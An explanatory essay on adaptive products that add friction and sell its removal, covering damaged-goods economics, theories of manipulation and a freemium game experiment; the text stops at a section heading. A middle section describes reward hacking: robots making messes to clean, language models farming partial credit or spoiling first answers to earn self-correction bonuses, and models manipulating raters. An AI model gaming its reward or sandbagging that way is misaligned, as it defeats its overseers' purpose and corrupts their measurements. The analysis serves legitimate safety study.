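# Detecting adaptive systems that learn to create obstacles and sell their removal

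## Creating an obstacle and selling its removal: terms and background

Many digital products are free to start using and earn money from small purchases later. In a mobile puzzle game, for example, a player might get twenty-five moves to clear a board of coloured tiles. If the moves run out with three tiles left, the game offers five more for about a dollar. A player who declines has to start the level again, and after several failures may have to wait half an hour before the next attempt.

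The move limit and the wait are both *friction*, meaning any difficulty, delay, limit or inconvenience that a product puts between users and what they want from it. The five extra moves are *relief*, something on sale that removes or reduces the friction. Selling relief is not improper in itself. Limited moves are part of what makes the game a puzzle, and many people play such games for years without paying. The concern is with a narrower practice, the *friction-then-sell strategy*, which means imposing or increasing friction because doing so raises sales of relief. For example, a company or its software might make a level harder than it would otherwise be because harder levels sell more moves. The definition depends on the reason for the friction, so two games may have equally hard boards and sell the same moves at the same price, while only one of them follows the strategy.

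*Dynamic difficulty adjustment* means automatically changing how hard a game is for a particular player, based on that player's behaviour. It usually serves to keep weaker players from giving up and stronger ones from getting bored. The software may include an *optimizer*, a program that tries variations, measures the results and shifts towards whatever scored best. The quantity it works to increase, such as revenue, playing time or user ratings, is its *objective*. (In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, this is usually called the reward.) If a player is stuck on a level, an optimizer with playing time as its objective will probably make the level easier, but one with revenue as its objective may get a better score from a level that the player fails by a single move, provided this does not happen so often that the player quits. The industry calls users leaving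 a product *churn*. It is the main limit on friction in such a system, because users who leave stop buying.

### Designed, rule-based and learned friction

Suppose level 40 of the game is unusually hard and sales of extra moves peak there. The friction may be designed, meaning that a person chose the layout and every player gets the same board. Whether that person wanted to increase sales or just liked hard levels, an investigator can ask them about it, and can probably find an email or a design document to read.

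A person may also have written a rule that personalizes the level by giving the harder of two boards to players who have bought moves before. Players then learn less by comparing notes on level 40, because they have not all played the same board. But anyone with access to the code can still see that the rule refers to past purchases and draw conclusions about its purpose.

Learned friction leaves no such trace. Here the engineers let an optimizer choose the board, give it data about each player, and set revenue as the objective. Nobody writes a rule about past buyers, but if those players tend to pay after a near miss, the optimizer will shift towards showing them near misses. This is a *learned strategy*, a pattern of behaviour that an optimizer arrived at from data or reward rather than one that a person specified. No line of code describes the strategy, which exists only as numbers in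 a statistical model, and the engineers can sincerely deny that they built it.

The boundary between rules and learning is blurred in practice. When a company writes its rules by hand, tests fifty versions on live users and keeps the one that earns most, its staff are doing the optimizing that a learning program would otherwise do. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, raise this possibility for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos a user sees. They argue that even if such a program optimizes only short-term measures, repeated retraining and tuning may push it towards long-term manipulative strategies that raise profits.

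The drift doesn't require computers either. Odlyzko (2003), in *Privacy, Economics, and Price Discrimination on the Internet*, discusses price discrimination, which means charging different customers different prices for the same goods or services. In his account, neither the managers who set railway freight rates in the nineteenth century nor the American college administrators who set tuition fees in the twentieth were aiming for price discrimination. They arrived at it through small changes that "seemed best for their institutions".

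### Making a product worse on purpose

Economists have written about deliberate inconvenience since at least 1849, when the French engineer Jules Dupuit asked why some railway companies ran third-class carriages with wooden benches and no roof. A roof would have cost a few thousand francs, which was too little to explain its absence. Dupuit concluded that the companies treated the poor badly in order "to frighten the rich", so that passengers who could afford second class would not travel third. *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) quotes his explanation at length.

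The companies did this because they did not know what each traveller would pay. Diemer (2011) explains in *La différenciation des prix chez Walras* that Dupuit thought the producer had to guess, and that he saw the different classes as a way to make travellers sort themselves. Dupuit did not condemn differential pricing in general. On Diemer's reading, he thought it did society an immense service because it paid for things that a single price could not support and let in buyers whom a single price would have excluded.

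The modern term, "damaged goods", comes from Deneckere and McAfee (1996), who observed in *Damaged Goods* that manufacturers may damage part of their own output to price discriminate. One of their examples, which Varian retells, is IBM's LaserPrinter E. It was identical to the standard model except for a chip that made it pause, so it printed five pages a minute instead of ten. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, adds the example of a Sharp DVD player. Both the cheaper model and the more expensive one could play European discs, but the plastic cover of the cheaper model's remote control hid the necessary button, so enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover.

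An invented example shows when creating an obstacle and selling its removal is profitable, and who gains. A company sells a season of new game levels, and extra copies cost it nothing. Eager players would pay up to $10 for the season and casual players up to $4. The company can also sell a slowed version with long waits between levels, which is worth $5 to an eager player and $3 to a casual one. If the slowed version costs $3, an eager player who buys it comes out $2 ahead. To get eager players to buy the full version instead, the company must leave them at least $2 ahead, so it can charge at most $8.

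| | 50 eager and 50 casual players | 30 eager and 70 casual players |
|---|---|---|
| Best single price for the full version | $10, only eager players buy | $4, everyone buys |
| Revenue at that price | $500 | $400 |
| Revenue with two versions, at $8 and $3 | $550 | $450 |
| Effect of the second version on each eager player | $2 better off | $4 worse off |
| Effect on each casual player | gets the slowed version instead of nothing | gets the slowed version instead of the full one |
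| Change in total value to company and players | up $150 | down $70 |

The company earns more from two versions in both columns. In the left-hand column, eager players also gain, because the company has to lower their price to keep them from switching to the cheap version. Casual players, who would otherwise have had nothing, pay exactly what the slowed version is worth to them. If it were priced a few cents below $3, they would gain too, and everyone would be better off. Deneckere and McAfee's paper is well known for this result, which depends on a single price shutting casual players out. In the right-hand column, casual players already had the full product, and the company slows it down for them only so that it can charge eager players double. Varian draws the general lesson that versions of this kind tend to help when they open a market that would otherwise go unserved, and to do harm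 when they do not. He also cautions that a gain for everybody requires much more stringent conditions when there are many types of buyer.

McAfee worked out when selling a damaged version of a product is profitable. Let *v* be what a buyer would pay for the full product, λ(*v*) what the same buyer would pay for the damaged one, and *c* the cost of making a unit of either. Selling the damaged version as well adds to profit if the ratio (λ(*v*) − *c*) / (*v* − *c*) falls as *v* rises, around the price that the seller would charge for the full product alone. This means the damage has to remove a larger share of the product's value for the keenest buyers. In the example, the slowed version keeps three quarters of its value for casual players but only half for eager ones. If the waits halved the value for both, the company's best prices for two versions in the left-hand column would be $7 and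 $2, which would bring in $450, less than selling the full version alone.

McAfee applies the same formula to discount coupons, which customers must spend time finding. The reasoning also extends to a waiting timer in a game. When copies cost nothing, a wait is a profitable kind of damage if the cost of users' time rises faster from one user to the next than the value they place on the product.

Digital goods make the practice even easier. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, model a seller who pays once to develop a product of a certain quality and can then copy or degrade it at no cost. The efficient outcome is for everyone to get the undamaged version, since each extra copy adds value and costs nothing, but a monopolist often won't provide it. In their model, a ban on selling several versions gets an undamaged product to more buyers, but it also leads the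 seller to invest less in the product's quality.

The defence of damaged goods may carry over only partly to a product that adjusts itself to each user. A third-class passenger could see the missing roof before buying a ticket, but a player who gets a hard board does not see the easier one that somebody else got. The usual reason for the damage is also missing. In Varian's model, a seller damages the cheap version because it cannot tell who would pay more. A seller who could tell would provide the best quality to everyone and charge each buyer an individual price. An adaptive game may have detailed records on every player and still sell extra moves at one posted price, so it can tailor the difficulty but not the price. Making the board harder for a player already known to pay brings nobody new into the market.

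A defender could still repeat Dupuit's argument for the game as a whole, that revenue from the players who pay keeps it free for those who do not. That may well be true, but it does not show that anything had to be hidden from the paying players. Odlyzko predicted that price discrimination would grow mainly in concealed forms, because people dislike it when they notice it.

Dupuit inferred the railway companies' motive without seeing their papers, by comparing the small saving with the likely effect on second-class sales. McAfee ran an experiment. Several consultants had told him that Federal Express held back second-day packages so that customers would not choose the cheaper service in the hope of next-day delivery. In March 2006 he posted next-day and second-day packages from Pasadena to four destinations at the same time. Three of the second-day packages sat in a Los Angeles facility for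 a day and then reached their destinations in a day. This was a *black-box test*, which uses only what an outsider can observe of a system, without access to its code, data or staff. The result is decent evidence of a delay, though from a tiny sample. It is weaker evidence of the motive, because a depot might also hold packages back to even out its workload.

To investigate the motive, one would want a *sale-off comparison* between the friction a system imposes when relief is for sale and the friction it imposes when relief is not. In Dupuit's case, that would mean finding a railway line with no second class and checking whether its third-class carriages had roofs.

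### Rival accounts of manipulation

Profitable friction may be ordinary pricing or manipulation, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential account in the first family. It defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert when people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it if they tried. Manipulation therefore differs from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes every acceptable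 option but one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that nagging and guilt trips are impossible to miss, yet most people would call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that these are mostly failed attempts at hiding, but that seems strained for nagging, which nobody tries to hide.

The trickery account of manipulation goes back to a 1996 paper by the philosopher Robert Noggle. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes it as trying to get people to violate what the manipulator takes to be norms of belief, desire or emotion, for instance by getting them to believe something false or fear something harmless. On the pressure account, manipulation means making things worse for people who do not comply, with less force than coercion. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) holds that each account captures only some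 of the clear cases, and tries to unite them.

Carroll and colleagues take a different approach, with automated systems in mind. They do not settle on a definition. They set out four dimensions from which one could build it:

- Incentives: does influencing people in this way increase the reward that the system receives in training? In the puzzle game there is a path from the difficulty of the board, through the player's frustration and purchases, to revenue. A path of that kind is enough for an incentive, though it does not show that the system acts on it.
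- Intent: can one understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective?
- Covertness: how far are people unaware of what the system is doing to their behaviour, beliefs or preferences?
- Harm: would the person have been better off, on balance, without the action?

These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same obstacle. If the game announced on its opening screen that boards get harder for players who have bought moves before, this would not be manipulation on the hidden-influence account. Carroll and colleagues lean the same way, since they regard people who know about an influence as persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. On the pressure account it could still be manipulation, because the player faces a penalty until they pay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for deliberate efforts to make an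 action harder than necessary so that people will not take it, and sludge need not be secret either. The pressure account probably better explains why players resent visible waiting timers.

Disclosure can also be partial. Players who read "difficulty may vary" in the terms of service learn that the game adjusts its difficulty, but not what triggers the adjustment. A person may not know how a system decides, how its makers trained it, or even that it exists. Carroll and colleagues find no agreement on which of these gaps in knowledge makes an influence covert.

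Now suppose the company announces nothing. A player who loses by one move will probably blame a careless turn. If the software arranged the near miss, that belief is false, and the player may pay because of it, which is enough for trickery. The near miss is also hidden influence if it works by exploiting a weakness, such as reluctance to abandon something after putting effort into it. The pressure account fits poorly because the player, though facing a real loss, does not feel that anyone is imposing it. This supports Noggle's complaint that neither the trickery account nor the pressure account covers every case alone.

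An obstacle may also be aimed at a vulnerable person, such as a player who tends to spend late at night or after a run of losses. Susser and colleagues argue that digital data makes this kind of targeting newly possible. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which said the company could work out when teenage users felt stressed or worthless. (Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements.) A general notice on the opening screen does little for such a player, who would need to know what the software is responding to at that moment. On the pressure account, the same wait or lost level puts more pressure on someone who is less able to walk away, and harm is more likely if the money was needed elsewhere. The optimizer can learn this targeting from data in which purchases follow certain hours or losses, without representing anyone as vulnerable.

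### Why intent is hard to apply

Susser and colleagues' definition requires intention, but it is not obvious who, if anyone, intends a learned strategy. The engineers intended to raise revenue and may never have considered near misses, and the optimizer has no purposes in the everyday sense.

One could attribute the intention to the company. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Marcia Baron's argument that manipulators need not be aware of an intent to manipulate. They need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they do it. A company that lets a revenue optimizer control a game's difficulty and never checks how this affects players seems to fit that description, at least if the danger is well known.

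The alternative is to define intent so that it can apply to software. Carroll and colleagues do this by referring to reasoning and planning, and they insist that these terms imply nothing about minds and do not relieve designers of responsibility. They also report a more exact test by their co-author Ashton, which draws on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result when it occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Three of these conditions are easy to check for the puzzle game, which could have served another board, registers every purchase and scores higher for each one. Foresight is harder to check because many learning systems contain no explicit model of the consequences of their actions, only a record, spread over many numbers, of which actions have scored well in which circumstances.

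Optimizers learn partly by trying things at random, so a system might serve one unfair board to one player while exploring. A definition that ignored intent and considered only incentive, covertness and harm would count this as manipulation, although it is closer to an accident.

One test avoids part of this problem without looking inside the system. Kenton and colleagues, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, describe agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For friction, the corresponding test is a sale-off comparison, in which the company stops selling extra moves but lets the optimizer keep learning. If the boards get easier, the earlier difficulty was there for the sake of sales, whatever one thinks about machine intentions. The optimizer has to keep learning because a system whose training has ended may go on serving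 the same hard boards even when there is nothing left to sell.

### What to ask of a particular case

Investigating a suspected product means asking whether friction rose compared with an earlier period or with what other users experienced, whether it rose because relief was for sale, whether users knew, and whether it harmed them. Courts and regulators apply their own legal tests, not all of which require intent, but they need largely the same facts.

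The first question is a matter of measurement, and outsiders can sometimes settle it. Most accusations have difficulty with the second. A company that sells relief from friction has an incentive to add it, but a system may lack the data or training to act on that incentive, and difficulty can rise for reasons unrelated to sales. Asking people whether they noticed anything is not enough to answer the third. Carroll and colleagues point out that users may be mistaken about how a system works, and that the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

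Whether a friction-then-sell strategy harms a player depends on the alternative it is compared with, which could be the same game with easier boards, a game that charges an entry price, or no game at all. In the example of the two versions, the eager players faced the same two prices in both columns, but they were $2 better off in one and $4 worse off in the other. The difference came entirely from what the company would have charged if it had never made the slowed version.

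## Learning agents that make a mess in order to be rewarded for cleaning it

A learning system can learn to create a problem and then solve it for reward, even where there are no customers or prices. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up during a shift. It can maximize its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back onto it and cleaning it again. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the similar example of an office robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes, and so may make more messes to clean up. The paper uses this example to illustrate *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose.

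Both robots are imaginary, but researchers understand well how a real learner would arrive at the strategy. A reinforcement learner first tries actions more or less at random, then more often repeats the ones that tend to come before a reward. Suppose the floor is clean and the robot can either wait or tip out its bin. Neither action earns a reward immediately, but tipping out the bin lets the robot clean again and collect a point. Once the learning algorithm credits some of that point to the earlier action, tipping out the bin scores better than waiting, and the robot does it more often.

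The credit the earlier action gets depends on the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, dumping the dirt is worth at least 0.9 points because of the cleaning that follows. If γ is 0, the learner ignores later rewards, so dumping is worth no more than waiting.

If a robot gets +1 for cleaning up dirt and 0 for dumping it, each loop of dumping and cleaning earns +1. A hundred loops earn 100 points and leave the floor as it was. With a one-point penalty for dumping, the loop earns 0, while cleaning up dirt that was already there still earns +1. The penalty has to match the reward, since a half-point penalty would leave a gain of half a point per loop. It also has to cover every way of making a mess, because a robot penalized only for emptying its bin could still knock over a plant pot and earn a point for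 cleaning up the soil.

Russell and Norvig propose rewarding the robot for having a clean floor, which is what the owner wants, rather than for cleaning. The robot then gains nothing by making a mess and cleaning it up, but its score depends on what it can detect. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for not seeing any messes might close its eyes.

### Bonuses for progress

Such loops also occur in real experiments, often because of well-meant bonuses. When the reward for finishing a task comes late or rarely, engineers add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The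 agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a bonus on the part of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each step forward. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point. With no time limit, the agent can keep adding to its score this way without ever reaching the goal.

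The general solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can be a rough estimate of how close that state is to success. The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is then

*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The agent still earns 2 points for a step forward, but it now loses 4 for a step back, the usual 1 plus 3 for the drop in potential. The round trip therefore loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus. Slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero.

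Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which strategies are best. Over a whole task, the bonuses cancel except for the potential at the start and at the end. In any state *s*, the bonus lowers the long-run value of every available action by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus guarantees this in every environment. The charge for dumping dirt fits the formula if the potential of a room is minus the amount of dirt on its floor, at least when the learner does not discount future rewards.

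The guarantee protects the original objective, whatever that is, which limits its use for products that sell relief. If a game's optimizer is meant to maximize revenue and the best way to do that is to make levels harder, a potential-based bonus for keeping players happy will not change that strategy.

Designers of language-model agents now use the same idea. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on tasks such as moving a wake-up alarm to an earlier time and switching off all the others. After each turn, a program checks how many requirements the agent has met, and the reward is proportional to the change in that number. An agent that switched an alarm back on would lose what it had earned for switching it off. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) scores long computing tasks in a similar way, with a measure of progress that falls when the agent destroys completed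 work. The researchers add a task to the training set only if all fourteen of their attempts to game its progress score earn nothing.

Both methods depart from the 1999 result by letting the agent keep credit for progress made in an unfinished attempt. Ma and colleagues show that the best strategies stay the same if the task can be solved, whereas Hu and colleagues accept that their method changes the objective. Neither method lets the agent earn extra reward by undoing work and redoing it.

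Without such protection, language models do find loops. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps of an argument they have already completed. Its remedy is a penalty of 0.3 for circling without reaching the right answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a small area collecting the same items and never finished the race. These agents collected a reward repeatedly but did not damage anything in order to repair it, so they are only partial counterparts to the vacuum cleaner.

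### Models that earn a bonus for correcting themselves

A closer counterpart is a language model that earns a bonus for improving on its own first answer. It can increase the bonus by making the first answer worse. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a training method that gives such a bonus. The model answers a mathematics or programming problem, reads an instruction saying there might be an error, and answers again. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the second stage of training, the second answer also earns a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the first and second answers and α is 10.

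| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second, with bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on the sums would do best by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, however, each answer gets credit only for its own reward, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Spoiling the first answer then loses a point and gains nothing, so this choice works as a safeguard, although they do not present it as one.

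More generally, a wrong first answer loses 1 point immediately and raises the later bonus by α, which is worth γα at the time of the first answer. If the second answer is equally likely to be right whether the first is right or wrong, deliberately answering the first wrong increases the expected discounted reward when γα is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which makes γα 0.8, so that experiment did not create the incentive either. With α = 10, any γ above 0.1 would have created it.

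They were more worried about the opposite failure, in which the model gives the best first answer it can and then barely changes it. They added the large bonus to prevent this. On a set of mathematics problems, SCoRe raised first-answer accuracy from 52.6% to 60.0%, the same as a version without the bonus, so the bonus did not visibly reduce accuracy. On a programming test, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems out of 164, which is probably noise.

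There is one report of the exploit happening, in Abbasloo and Cheng's *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026). They train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, rule on that argument and then answer again. They note that rewarding corrections gives a model an incentive to degrade its first answer, and that this "has been observed in this codebase". They give no figures and do not say which version of the reward produced the behaviour, so the report is evidence that the exploit occurs but not of how often.

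The reward they settled on leaves little to gain from it. A right first answer earns 1 point and a right final answer normally earns another. The final answer earns 2 if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong. A model that is right throughout therefore gets 2 points, and one that starts wrong and recovers gets at most 2. (A correct ruling on the opposing argument adds 0.4 in either case.)

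Abbasloo and Cheng also measured the accuracy of first answers directly. Averaged across nine benchmarks, it rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for the base model Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Training improves first answers anyway, so a rise could still hide some spoiling. They therefore also compared these results with models trained for accuracy alone, which reached 54.1% and 37.0%. If the self-correcting models were spoiling their first answers, the effect was too small to see.

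They reran SCoRe on the same two models. First answers again improved with training, to 55.3% and 32.9%. The second figure, for Gemma, is about four points below what the other methods achieved, as one would expect from spoiling. But the gap could also arise because SCoRe deliberately holds first answers close to those of the untrained model for half of the training, and results varied a good deal between runs.

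### When friction pays

A system that learns from revenue faces a similar calculation, except that its users can leave. Suppose an optimizer can make a level harder for a particular player. Let *q* be the resulting increase in the chance that the player buys extra moves, and *p* the price of the moves. Let *c* be the increase in the chance that the player leaves the game for good, and *V* the revenue that the player would bring in later by staying. The harder level adds *q* × *p* to expected revenue from sales now and takes away *c* × *V* from expected revenue later. If extra moves cost nothing to supply, friction pays when

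*qp* > *cV*, which is the same as *V* < *qp*/*c*.

The vacuum cleaner is the special case in which every spill leads to a rewarded cleaning (*q* = 1) and there is no customer to lose (*c* = 0), so making a mess always increases its reward.

A field experiment in a free mobile game has measured how difficulty affects spending, but the numbers below are invented to illustrate the inequality. Suppose the harder level raises the chance of a $4 purchase by two percentage points, so *q* is 0.02 and the expected gain is 8 cents. If it also raises the chance that the player quits by two points, friction is profitable only when the player's future revenue is below $4.

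Suppose a typical player who stays will spend 50 cents a week for twelve more weeks, or $6. The harder level then costs 12 cents in expected future revenue, more than the 8 cents it brings in, so an optimizer that counts the full $6 will leave the level unchanged. If it counts only the first four weeks, or $2, the expected loss falls to 4 cents and it will make the level harder. It will do the same for any window shorter than eight weeks. An engineer who picks a measurement window, perhaps just to get experimental results sooner, may unknowingly decide whether the system learns to impose friction.

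Short-sightedness therefore has the opposite effect in the game from the one it had on the vacuum cleaner. The robot makes its mess first and collects its reward later, so a learner that ignores future rewards has no incentive to make one. In the game, the sale may follow the lost level within seconds, while the lost revenue comes weeks later, when the player would otherwise still have been spending. The incentive to add friction is strongest when the learner looks far enough ahead to count the sale but not the revenue lost after the player leaves.

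Counting the full $6 does not protect everyone. A player who has friends in the game or has played it for years may be much less likely to quit over one hard level. If *c* is 0.005 for that player, the threshold rises to $16.

| Extra chance of leaving (*c*) | Future revenue counted (*V*) | Expected gain from sales | Expected loss from leaving | What the optimizer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $2 (four weeks) | 8 cents | 4 cents | Make the level harder |
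| 0.02 | $6 (twelve weeks) | 8 cents | 12 cents | Leave it alone |
| 0.005 | $6 (twelve weeks) | 8 cents | 3 cents | Make the level harder |
| 0.005 | $20 | 8 cents | 10 cents | Leave it alone |

The learner therefore tends to target loyal players, unless they are also worth a great deal. It can do this using data on each player, without a concept of loyalty. Nobody has to write down the inequality, because comparing the total revenue from the two versions of the level accounts for both sides of it. The same logic applies to objectives other than revenue. For example, training on user ratings has produced language models that manipulate the people who rate them.

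The inequality omits some effects. Players who stay may still resent the hard levels and spend less, or warn their friends off the game, and these losses would make friction less profitable than the table indicates. A player may also pay to get past one near miss but notice a pattern by the tenth. A learner will account for these effects only if they change the revenue it counts.

A company could try to remove the incentive by penalizing the optimizer for making levels harder, as a designer might penalize the robot for dumping dirt. In the example, subtracting 8 cents from the optimizer's score each time would cancel the average gain. Dirt that comes out of the robot's bin is plainly the robot's doing, but a puzzle has no natural level of difficulty from which to measure an increase. To decide when to apply the penalty, the company would have to choose a baseline, such as the boards the optimizer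 would serve if extra moves were not for sale.

### Whose purpose the strategy defeats

The revenue learner differs from the robots in whom it harms. The owner of the vacuum cleaner wanted a clean floor and gets a machine that moves dirt around. When a revenue learner makes levels harder for committed players, the company gains 5 cents per player each time (8 cents in sales minus 3 cents in lost future revenue). If the company wanted revenue, the learner works as intended, and the players are worse off. Amodei and colleagues define reward hacking by the designer's intent, so this would count as reward hacking only if the company also meant the game to be fair.

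The learner with the four-week window is more like the robot. It measures a gain of 4 cents from each harder level over those four weeks, but the company loses 4 cents over the full twelve. This is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, and the company has a financial reason to find and correct it, for instance by lengthening the window. But a longer window would not help the committed players in the example, because making their levels harder remains profitable even when the company counts all the revenue they would bring in.

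## A field experiment on difficulty and spending in a free mobile game

Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, analysed an experiment on difficulty and spending in a free puzzle game resembling Candy Crush Saga. The company that ran the experiment expected players to spend more when the game was harder, but the players it gave easier boards spent more.

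Players clear levels in order by matching three or more pieces of the same colour within a limited number of moves or a set time. They have five lives, lose one each time they fail a level, and regain one every 30 minutes. After level 40 and every 20 levels after that, a gate blocks new levels for five days, although players can replay old ones. Each new player receives 70 coins and can buy more with real money. Players can spend coins on an extra life, immediate passage through a gate, or "extras" that make a board easier, such as a booster that reduces the number of colours. Passing a gate immediately costs the equivalent of $1, and the average purchase is about $4. The company also earns money from short video advertisements between rounds.

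The lives, the gates and the hard boards all create friction, and players can use coins to relieve each of them. The company had some reason to think that more friction would lead players to spend more. Across the first 100 levels, players were more likely to spend money in a round of a harder level (a correlation of 0.55). But a larger share of players also quit at harder levels (a correlation of 0.88). These correlations don't establish that difficulty caused either outcome, partly because hard levels tend to come later, when the remaining players are more committed.

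### How the company made boards easier

Everyone on a given level has the same goal, but the software places the pieces partly at random. To make a board easier, the company raised the chance that pieces of the same colour would land next to each other and the chance of special pieces that clear several others at once. These chances rose by 20% and 10%, respectively, for people who had played slightly fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week, and by 100% and 45% for those who had played five or fewer. There were two steps in between. The software recalculated the setting every midnight.

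A player would have noticed only better luck. The same method could also make boards harder without players noticing. Here, though, people wrote the rule, and they intended it to keep players who were starting to leave.

The experiment ran from 11 June to 3 August and covered about 330,000 players who had passed level 20 and had then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week. The company randomly assigned 41.8% of them, roughly 138,000 people, to the easier boards and left the rest with normal ones. It never made a board harder than normal. Ascarza and colleagues had records of all 79 million rounds these players had played since installing the game.

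### What happened on the first day

The comparison between the two groups is cleanest on the first day. After that, their playing habits differed, and the weekly rule gave different settings to different people in the easier-board group.

| First-day outcome | Normal boards | Easier boards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds played per player | 5.57 | 6.81 | +22% |
| New levels passed per player | 0.78 | 1.53 | +95% |
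| Chance of using an extra in a given round | 2.29% | 2.04% | −11% |
| Rounds with an extra, per player | 0.092 | 0.100 | +8% |
| Chance of spending money in a given round | 0.13% | 0.13% | none measurable |
| Rounds with money spent, per player | 0.0057 | 0.0069 | +21% |
| Chance of spending money on a gate, per round while at one | 0.105% | 0.124% | +18% |
| Chance of playing again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% | +9% |

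Players with easier boards won 51% of their rounds instead of 37%. They had less need of extras, so they used them less often in any one round. But they played more rounds, partly because they lost fewer lives. Even among players who still had lives left, those with easier boards were more likely to start another round within ten minutes. Multiplying the two changes gives 1.22 × 0.89, or about 1.09, close to the measured 8% rise in the use of extras over the day. (The check is a rough one, since the paper's baseline figures per day and per round do not agree with each other.)

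Players can buy extras with free coins, so the use of extras doesn't directly measure revenue. The chance of a real-money purchase in a given round was the same on easier and normal boards, but players on easier boards played about a fifth more rounds. Rounds with a purchase therefore also rose by about a fifth, from 57 per 10,000 players on normal boards to 69 on easier ones. Given the standard error, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere between 11% and 31%.

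### Why easier boards sold more

Part of the explanation is that people who keep playing have more occasions to buy. The rest is that players with easier boards were 15% more likely to spend coins on passing a gate when they were at one, although they spent 13% fewer coins on extras in a given round. Ascarza and colleagues attribute the spending at gates to progress, because someone who has just cleared several levels wants to see the next one and is willing to pay to reach it.

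The chance of spending real money at a gate rose too. Spending fewer coins on extras would leave players more for gates, which could explain the coin results, but it would also make them less likely to need real money. The real-money result is weaker than the others. It amounts to 19 additional rounds with a payment per 100,000 rounds at a gate, and the true rise could be as small as 3% or as large as 33%. The paper uses a 1% significance threshold in its other main tables but 3% in the table with the gate figures. Also, the company randomized who got easier boards, not who was at a gate, so the players at gates in the two groups may differ.

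Differences between players fit the account based on progress. The experiment increased purchases by about 55% more than average among players who began it unusually far from their next gate and so could clear more levels before reaching one. Players who had been stuck on a level for a long time played much more, but their spending rose unusually only at gates.

The experiment therefore does not show that friction is unprofitable. The gates are also friction, and the company added them to make money even though players are more likely to quit there than at ordinary levels. Making the boards easier increased spending on getting past the gates. The median player in the experiment had reached level 39, and a quarter had reached level 40 or beyond, so many players had probably quit because of the first gate. An optimizer that controlled both the boards and the gates might learn to make the boards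 before a gate easy and the gate itself harder to pass without paying.

Over 30 days, players with easier boards played on one more day than the others and completed ten more rounds. They also spent more money, but the company disguised the amounts. Ascarza and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at 8 cents per player in one passage and 7 cents in another. Roughly a fifth of it came from advertising. The rest would amount to about one extra purchase for every 70 players, at the average purchase price of $4.21 that they assume.

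The advertising part of the estimate is based on industry averages. The paper gives advertising revenue as 1.40 cents per round, but at that rate ten extra rounds would bring in 14 cents, more than the whole estimate. Its stated assumptions, $7 per thousand advertisements and one advertisement every five rounds, give 0.14 cents per round, which is consistent with the estimate. A summary from Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, says that advertising revenue rose by 21% and purchases by as much as 79%. In the paper, these percentages are the shares of the additional 8 cents that came from advertising and purchases.

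### Judging by the round or by the month

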